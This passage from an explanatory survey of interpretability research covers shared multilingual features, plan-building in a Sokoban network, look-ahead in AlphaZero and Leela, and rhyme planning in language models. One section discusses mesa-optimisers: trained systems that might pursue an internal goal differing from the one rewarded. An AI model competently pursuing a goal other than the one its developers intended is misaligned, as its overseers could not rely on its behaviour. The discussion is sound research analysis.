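They also added a direction to the activations to push the model towards a topic. To push it towards love, for example, they could subtract the activations for "hate" from those for "love" and add the difference. Directions calculated from English text generally worked better than directions from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the models used a neutral interlingua, directions from every language should work about equally well. But English directions might also work better simply because the models learned English best and represent its words with less noise.

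Another of their experiments points towards a representation of meaning shared between languages. They mixed the activations for "the capital of Canada is" in English with those for the same phrase in another language. Accuracy did not change much, but the language of the answer shifted. This fits a simple model in which one part of the activations represents Ottawa, another represents the language, and the two are added together.

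### Features that several languages share

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used attribution graphs to study how it answered. In Anthropic's summary, the same core features for smallness and for opposites are active in all three languages. Together they activate a feature for largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

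To test this account, the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from another prompt, and the model gave a synonym in each language. They also found that English has a privileged position, because the shared features connect more directly to English output words. Words in other languages depend more on additional language-specific features.

Patching experiments also separate meaning from language. Suppose one prompt calls for the French word for "flower" and another for the German word for "lemon". If a model stores the language separately from the concept, a researcher should be able to patch only "French" from the first prompt into the second and get "citron", French for "lemon". *LangFIR* (2026) cites patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues (2025) as evidence that language and concept are separable. According to *Separating Syntax from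 Language* (2026), patching studies place the choice of language earlier in the network than the concept. A model that worked out the meaning before the language would show the opposite order. The model may determine the output language early but use it only in the last layers.

Grammar is partly shared as well. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traced how models from five families make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The models often reused some of the same components across languages. This reuse depended more on whether agreement required the same operation in both languages than on whether the languages belonged to the same broad class.

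### Interlingua, pivot or shared features?

A model's shared representations depend on which languages it learned, so they are not a neutral interlingua. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models that also learned a second language. After aligning each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, the study measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. A concept like "wedding dress" could move towards either end of a contrast, depending on the second language. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models by more than the English-only models differed from each other. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) cites findings that models whose training did not centre on English show different pivot patterns.

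The evidence is also against a strict English pivot, in which the model translates its input into English, processes it in English and translates the result back. Function words often don't go through an English phase, and most of the activations in Llama-2's middle layers do not point towards words in English or any other language. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. The paper argues that models process information in the language of the input. This result is weak evidence about their internal workings, because translating a question can lose important details, but it does show that English is not always the best language for questioning a model.

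Shared features with language-specific parts fit the results best. On this account, a model represents much of a sentence's meaning in the same way in every language, adds language-specific information separately, and is biased towards the language that dominated its training. This supports the old interlingua design's separation of meaning from language, but not its assumption that the shared part is neutral. Most of the evidence comes from single words and simple facts. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which studies how shared concept spaces emerge during training, cautions that these spaces may behave differently when a model translates whole sentences or reasons.

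Distinctions that English lacks would make a harder test. French and German each have an informal "you" ("tu" and "du") and a polite one ("vous" and "Sie"), but English has only "you". A model that translated French into German through English would lose this distinction unless the rest of the sentence made it clear. If the model keeps the distinction, a researcher could look for the features that represent it, remove them, and check whether the model then confuses "du" with "Sie" while still translating everything else correctly.

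## Do game-playing networks search through future moves?

A planning program chooses an action by working out what would follow from it. Before deep learning, engineers wrote such programs for chess, puzzles and route-finding, and most of these programs relied on search.

### The parts of a classical planner

A search program works with states, which are complete descriptions of a situation, such as the position of every piece on a board. A transition model gives the state that each action leads to. A heuristic determines which state to explore next, and a value function scores the results so the program can choose between them.

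In A*, a standard search algorithm, the program explores the state n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach n and h(n) is an estimate of the steps remaining. A state that took 4 steps to reach and seems to be 6 steps from the goal has a total of 10. The program explores it before a state that took 3 steps and seems to be 9 steps away.

Forward search starts from the current state, backward search starts from the goal, and bidirectional search does both until the two meet. Bidirectional search can save a lot of work. With three options at every step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten steps, but two five-step searches cover only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 sequences. Programs also save work by pruning, which means dropping a sequence that looks unpromising. When a sequence reaches a dead end, the program backtracks to the last point where it had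 another option.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network could have a plan without searching, for example if it had learned which route usually works in similar positions. A language model that settles on a rhyme before writing the line could likewise have done so without searching. Finding a plan that guides a network's actions therefore shows that the network has a plan and uses it, but showing that it searched requires evidence of how it produced the plan.

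### Extra computation in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error. It received a reward for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. Researchers call this training model-free because it uses no explicit model of how moves change the game. The best version has three convolutional layers, which run three times for every move and keep their activations from one move to the next. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

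Guez and colleagues found a clue that the network might be planning when they gave it more time. They made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running on the same picture. The network's success rate on harder levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without convolution did not improve.

More time would help a program that searches, but it could also help a network that only refines its analysis of the current board. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, so their results do not show what the network computes.

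Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network and found that it often creates this extra time by moving the player in a circle before making an irreversible push. On levels where placing the first box too soon can block the solution, the network without extra time pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early. But the benefit of extra time was unrelated to how many states A* had to explore on the same level. If the network were running something like A*, extra time should have helped most on the levels that require the most search.

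### Reading a plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a network of this design. They chose two concepts in advance, each defined for every square of the board:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it

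Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could label the squares only after the network had finished a level, because the labels describe what it went on to do.

They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 activations that one layer holds for a square. The same kind of probe trained on the board itself did far worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the board probes a lot but barely helped the activation probes. The network evidently stores its future moves at the matching positions in its grid of activations.

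When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, they formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. The researchers thought this strongly resembled parallel bidirectional search. In some levels, a short route that turned out to be blocked was replaced by a longer one, which suggests that the network evaluates its plans. These observations come from selected examples, but a broader measurement showed that the predictions became steadily more accurate when the player stood still for five steps, as they should if the network was improving its plan.

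To test whether the network uses the plan, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of levels when the routes were for the player and in 80.6% when they were for a box. Adding random directions of similar size produced the long route in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels. The plan clearly affects behaviour, but the researchers repeated the "never" signal at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the network had compared the two routes itself.

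Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels by trying to change the direction of single moves. With their probe for box movement, 49.3% of these changes succeeded. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. For the player's movement, the rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%. They also looked for a score attached to each plan but found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing plans.

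### Path channels and the filters that extend them

A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced how the weights build the plan. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 record future movement, which they called path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box there will move right.

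Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box will cross it going right and another will later cross it going down, the later move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

To check these labels, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

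They also edited the channels to make the network take a different action, and compared the success rates with those of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the player's next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for player movement | 20.7% |

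The channels for the next action lie just before the output, so their high score is unsurprising. Their large gain over the probe is for player movement, while for box movement the margins of error overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so editing along the probe's direction changed those channels as well as the right ones. The probe therefore found real information but was a poor guide to where it is stored in the network.

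The weights between the path channels form a procedure with four main parts:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the player start short path segments beside them.
2. Plan-extension kernels, which are filters covering 3 × 3 squares, lengthen each segment by one square at a time. They work forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and those that continue straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn.
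3. Obstacles such as walls put negative values into the path channels, which stop the extension. The same kernels then carry the negative values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can emerge. This is the network's form of backtracking.
4. Where two directions compete at one square, their short-term channels inhibit each other until only the stronger remains. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

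Other channels then turn the box's route into a route for the player and pick out the next move.

### One path traced by hand

A simplified case shows how these parts work together. Suppose a box is at (0, 0) and a target is at (2, 2), counting squares down and then right, with walls just below and just to the right of the target. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down.

| Stage | Down, then right | Right, then down |
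|---|---|---|
| Segments start at the box and the target | Down from (0, 0); right from (2, 1) | Right from (0, 0); down from (1, 2) |
| The kernels add one square to each | Down from (1, 0); right from (2, 0) | Right from (0, 1); down from (0, 2) |

Both routes are now complete because the parts that started at the box have met the parts that started at the target. The kernels would next extend the first route right from (2, 2), past the target, but the target and the wall beyond it add negative values that prevent this.

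"Down" and "right" are both active at the box's square, so the network still has to select one. Suppose "down" has an activation of 0.60 and "right" has 0.50, and that at each update the stronger gains half the difference between them while the weaker loses the same amount. The values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15, then 1.35 and −0.25, so a small initial advantage is enough to eliminate "right". The extension kernels can then carry the negative value along the rest of the route that starts with "right", leaving the route down, down, right, right.

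The real network behaved much like this in a level with two equally good routes. It settled on "down" during its second step. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active, as the account predicts.

The researchers tested backtracking in a similar way. In one large level, a path growing from the target ran into a wall, faded back to an earlier junction and then took the other branch. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the path stayed and the network's plan went straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan faded sharply next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term channels. They say the rate is lower in short-term channels because negative values there also serve other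 purposes, such as choosing between directions. That explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by filtering out those cases.

This is much stronger evidence about procedure than the arrows, because the weights apply to every level, not only to the examples someone chose to draw. The researchers also found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, and most of these networks clearly showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The account still leaves 21 channels unexplained and does not cover how the network switches between boxes. A tiny change to a level also sometimes alters the plan for no apparent reason.

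### Where the network departs from textbook search

The Sokoban network has recognisable counterparts to most parts of a classical planner, but they work differently.

| | Textbook search | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it explores | Complete arrangements of the boxes and the player | Movements from single squares |
| Order | One state after another, chosen by a heuristic | Many path segments at the same time |
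| Transition model | Gives the full result of any action | Partly present, as the shift of one square built into each kernel |
| Value | A score kept separately from the plan | The strength of the activations that also store the plan |
| Choice | The plan with the best score | Usually the first route to connect, with a bias towards some directions |

The most revealing difference is in how the network comes to favour short routes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, its path channels contain no score that penalises long routes, even though training penalises every step. The network normally chooses a short route because its kernels add squares at a fixed rate, so a short route connects first.

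The researchers tested an unusual prediction of this explanation by starting the network with two partly built routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short one. A planner that compared total lengths would have taken the short route both times.

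The plan also weakens as it gets longer. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger boards its paths fade after 10–15 squares. It could solve one zigzag level up to 15 × 15 but no larger. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 × 25, which is good evidence that the researchers had identified the right weights. Multiplying them by 1.4 could leave the plan stuck in a loop on a very large board. A textbook search would run out of time or memory on large boards, but its earlier steps would not fade.

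The architecture favours this solution. A convolutional filter applies the same small operation at every square, and the network repeats its layers for every move, so it can easily learn a rule such as "extend the path by one square". Engineers built in the grid and the repetition, and the network learned the rest in training. The researchers acknowledge that another kind of network might solve Sokoban differently.

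### The claim to have found a learned optimiser

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They worried that this goal could differ from the one its training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the Sokoban network settles whether such systems exist, citing its planning process and what they regard as a learned value function in the path channels. This value function differs from the training reward, though harmlessly, by ignoring the penalty for each step.

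The planning process is well supported, but the value function is more open to dispute. The activations influence which route the network takes, and targets and obstacles raise or lower them, so they act partly as a score. However, they also depend on which kernels happened to extend the path and on a built-up preference for "down" over "right". One could equally say that the network has no separate representation of its goal, only a process that usually ends with boxes on targets. Whether it counts as an optimiser then depends on whether the definition requires an explicit objective. The practical worry about optimisers is that they might competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations. The longer-route experiment shows only a small version of this, in activations the researchers had set by hand.

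### A chess engine's concepts in AlphaZero

Hand-built chess engines combine search with an evaluation function that engineers wrote. Stockfish 8, one of the strongest, scores a position by adding up terms for factors such as the pieces on the board, their mobility, king safety and each side's threats. It searches ahead for the line that leads to the best score.

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. It has a network, which suggests moves and predicts the result, and a hand-built search that uses the network to explore future positions. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) investigated what the network had learned. They took Stockfish 8's evaluation terms as hypotheses and added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops.

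They used positions from a database of human games to train a linear probe for each concept at every layer, and repeated this for copies of the network saved throughout its training. The untrained copy, which had random weights, and the raw input served as baselines. For many concepts, the probes did poorly on copies saved before about 32,000 training steps. In later copies, their accuracy rose quickly over the first ten or so layers and then levelled off. The network had therefore learned to compute many of the engineers' quantities, or something close to them.

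One exception is Stockfish's "threats" term, which became easier for probes to predict as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it became stronger still. AlphaZero may have replaced the engineers' idea of a threat with a better one, but the probes can't show what that is. Looking only for Stockfish's terms can't reveal ideas the engineers lacked, so *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searched for concepts beyond human knowledge.

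The probe's errors are also weak evidence of look-ahead. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the probe rated White much too highly, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score evaluates the board before the capture, while the network's activations may already reflect it. But a network could also learn that an undefended queen is bad for its owner without considering any future position. As the researchers note, their method finds correlations and doesn't show what the network uses.

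### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. The version that most researchers study uses a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Even without Leela's search, this network plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It was trained to predict the moves that a search program explored most, so it learned to imitate the results of a classical method without seeing the steps.

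In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the chess network Leela considers future moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should choose the knight move partly because of the later rook move to h4.

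They used activation patching. They made a copy of each board and altered one detail, which changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then replaced the original board's activations with those from the altered copy, one square at a time. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

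One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the first move. One of its weights links the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that weight alone to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

The network also has 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that leaves the third move's destination square through the heads for the piece that would be standing there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The heads work somewhat like a transition model, since they link a piece on a future square to the squares it could reach next. Engineers provided part of this knowledge by listing, in the input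 for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it.

Finally, a simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. These results are good evidence that Leela uses information about a future move. The researchers selected puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela does this in ordinary play. The effects were also weaker when the opponent did not reply by capturing on the square where the first piece had landed. Following one line of moves also falls short of search, which involves comparing several lines.

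In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests and found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, which are the fifth and seventh when both sides' moves are counted. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, though higher than on a random network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

Cruz also studied 609 positions with two about equally good first moves. Disrupting the destination square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. We would expect this if Leela compares the two lines. It is the closest evidence so far to search in the full sense.

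However, the mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered when the opponent captured on the first move's destination square, and mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. In some other types of puzzle, no single head had much effect. Leela seems to have different mechanisms for different patterns, unlike a textbook search, which applies the same procedure to every position. Cruz concedes that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

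### Correct moves that Leela finds and then rejects

A network can compute the right answer by a method researchers have identified and still give the wrong one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in Leela by adapting the logit lens to see which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Many of these puzzles needed only two moves by the player to reach checkmate.

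A network that changes its preferred move from layer to layer will sometimes pick the right one by luck. To check for this, Sandmann and colleagues ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and found evidence that the network was looking ahead. The third move's destination was again unusually important, the same attention weight carried information back to the first move, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

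What the network did instead followed a pattern. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The researchers suspected that later layers favour safe play, and they used Stockfish 8's evaluation terms to measure this. For a concept c, such as the safety of one's own king, they calculated

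preference = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes Stockfish's score for the concept. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 50 and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a preference of −22, while one that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has a preference of +6. In Leela, early and middle layers favoured attack, and the late layers moved towards safety.

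They then changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. Changing the activations in random directions helped much less.

The result supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides the solutions, but the change also let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no solution to override. Chess puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network bolder would probably help with them in general. Sandmann and colleagues also did not trace how the late layers produce the preference.

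They ruled out one other explanation, that training had taught Leela to prefer the safe move in these positions. When they ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, the targets gave the correct move an average weight of 93.1%. The late layers' preference for safe moves is probably a sensible rule for ordinary games that fails in rare positions. The last layer certainly improves play overall, since the network's rating in a tournament between layers was 2268 with it and 1670 without it.

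Finding a procedure in a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do, because the procedure may be only one of several processes that contribute to the output. Suppose look-ahead gives a sacrifice a score of 3 and a quiet move has a score of 2, so the sacrifice has a probability of 73%. If a late layer adds 2 to the quiet move's score, the sacrifice's probability falls to 27%. A patching experiment that removed look-ahead and lowered the sacrifice's score to 1 would reduce its probability further, to 5%. The experiment would correctly show that the network uses look-ahead, even though look-ahead doesn't determine its move.

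To predict the move, researchers would also need to know what else affects the scores in that position, and how strongly. The evidence that Leela uses information about future moves consists of changes in probability, which can be large without changing the preferred move. In the complete engine, a hand-built search can correct the network's choice. Given enough time, it solves the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search when it starts from the final layer's suggestions than from the previous layer's.

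## Do language models plan ahead when they write?

A language model writes one token at a time, and its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next one. It could improvise the second line of a rhyming couplet, looking for a rhyme only when the line has to end, or it could plan by choosing the rhyme word first and composing a line that leads up to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell them apart. Planning is possible in principle because, through attention, a rhyme word chosen at the line break could influence every later word, even though it isn't written until the end of the line.

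Researchers use "planning" to mean several things, listed here from the easiest to establish to the hardest:

- a probe can predict a later word from earlier activations
- those activations cause the model to write that word
- they also cause the words in between to lead up to it
- the model compares several possible continuations before choosing one, as a search program does

### A definition with two conditions

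Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that predicting a later word from activations is not enough. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. For an input of n tokens, they require a representation of some word or concept t that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: it causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
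- Backward planning: it causes the model to output earlier words that prepare for t.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

Their simplest test of both conditions uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" over "a" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a", even though they could predict the noun. Similarly, in another task, models with under 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still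 wrote "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then traced how the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an", using sparse features from transcoders. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five often corrected the choice, while multiplying random features did not. The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that called for "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

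The accountant features might also promote "an" directly, just because "an" and "accountant" often occur together. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the accountant features while holding all other features fixed. The effect on "an" was much weaker, so most of the original effect passes through other features, such as those for the article. This is good evidence of planning by the strict definition, but only one word ahead.

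### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues found a longer-range example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

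When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the middle of the line as well as its end, since the model dropped "like a", which suits an animal but not a habit. When they inserted a feature for "green" from another poem, the model could end the line with "green" even though it doesn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, they also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and inserting "green" at one position at a time, and only the change at the line break had an effect.

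These results meet both conditions, although the evidence is stronger for forward planning. The 70% figure measures only how the lines ended. The original evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one closed model, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?*. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

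In a later Anthropic study, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers edited it, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activation at the line break.

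With a strong enough edit, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd; one ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". This result is good evidence that the line break influences the rhyme in a much newer model, but weaker evidence of backward planning, because in the main published example the line changed only from "like a starving rabbit" to "like a ferocious mouse".

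### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues tested whether planning is common in open models. They used 23 of them, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method needs no transcoder. To push a model from rhymes with "brick" to rhymes with "rain", they collected 85 first lines for each sound, averaged the activations at one position near the end of the line, and calculated

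v = 1.5 × (average for "rain" lines − average for "brick" lines)

They then added v to the activations at that position in a new poem. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (2, 1) for "brick" lines and (0, 3) for "rain" lines. Then v is (−3, 3), and adding it changes an activation of (2.2, 0.9) to (−0.8, 3.9).

The first line of one poem ends in "reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B normally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick", but with steering it favoured "enduring sun and rain". In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one.

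Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by deleting the first line of each poem and the last word of the second, then asking the model for the missing word. A model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" has no rhyme to match, so if it still supplies words that rhyme with "brick" unusually often, the line itself must lead towards them. Every model supplied rhyming words more often than chance, and steered lines led towards the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led towards the original one. Steering towards a noun also changed the choice between "a" and "an" before it in all 23 models. The researchers concluded that implicit planning is universal and starts at or below 1 billion parameters.

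The change in rhyme is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. In most models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. An improvising model also has to use that word to choose its rhyme, so changing the sound recorded there would change its rhyme too. The test with the missing word is better evidence, but the word just before the rhyme might cause most of the effect. Many words can follow "bathed in a golden", but "light" is an obvious choice. A model that prepared for its rhyme only one or two words ahead could pass this test.

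Findings by Maar and colleagues in Gemma 2 9B suggest that the preparation often comes late. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line. In the "brick" poem, steering raised the model's score for "sun" minus its score for "every" from −2.6 to 5.48. Changing only those two heads raised the difference to 4.61, 89% of the full effect.

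### Rhymes that most models don't read from the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what a probe can find at the line break with what the model uses, across the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first words of the second line. The difference generally grew with model size.

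They then used activation patching on pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced the activations at one position, at every layer, with those from the other first line, and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with that line instead.

| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
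|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Among 11 smaller models from the same families, the figure for the line break never exceeded 7%. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information the probe found there. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. At around layer 30, patching the last word stopped affecting the rhyme, and patching the line break began to affect it. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. They traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing the output of these heads at the line break changed the rhyme in 46% of lines. A stricter version, which let through only information from the last word, changed it in 57%. Replacing fewer than four heads had almost no effect on the rhyme, and replacing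 random sets of heads had none.

These patching figures come from only five pairs of prompts. The 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But steering experiments, which used many more lines, gave the same result for all three large models. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

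Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break may encode a sound rather than a chosen word. The three heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the last word before it give that word at least 95% of their attention, so they may just copy its sound forward. Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme as a success and did not test whether the words in the middle of the line led up to it. Their result shows where the model stores the rhyme, but not whether it had picked "appear" before writing "and hoped that someone would".

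Experiments on still smaller models can easily seem to confirm the result from Haiku. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported that inserting a rhyme feature into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B worked at only one position, as in Haiku. But that position was the last token before the rhyme word, and according to a correction later that year, the line break has no such effect in these models. Inserting a feature for "around" just before the model produces the rhyme word may simply make it output "around".

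In a follow-up paper, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin inserted the feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line. Gemma 2 2B began the line with the inserted word in 703 of 720 cases but kept its usual rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem whose previous line ended on a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the change. This rules out the line break as the main place where Gemma 2 2B stores its rhyme, but the model could still plan using the last word of the previous line, which the experiment left unchanged.

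### Preparing for the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen also traced how Qwen-3 models complete couplets. In one example, the first line ends in "stayed" and Qwen-3 14B continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model shows little sign of having planned "laid" when it begins the second line. About halfway through, features that represent the approaching end of the line become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line. This brings forward features for the vowel and final consonant of "stayed", which eventually lead to "laid".

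To test this account, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserted those from another couplet. Qwen-3 14B then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, so the features influence a word several tokens later. The words in between also changed, but the changes did not prepare for the new rhyme. When the researchers kept steering towards that rhyme, the model produced it about as often after a line written under steering as after the original line.

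They did find some planning over a few words. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word became active shortly before the word appeared. For example, a feature for "night" became active before "in the night". When they activated such features while the models were writing children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a phrase that fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Few stories both stayed coherent and prepared for the word before using it.

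Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on ordinary text does little to encourage planning. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an", training still supplies "an" before the model predicts the noun, so the mistake never makes the next prediction harder. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, so it may encourage planning more. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions, which fits this idea, but neither study tested it directly.

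### Distance and alternatives

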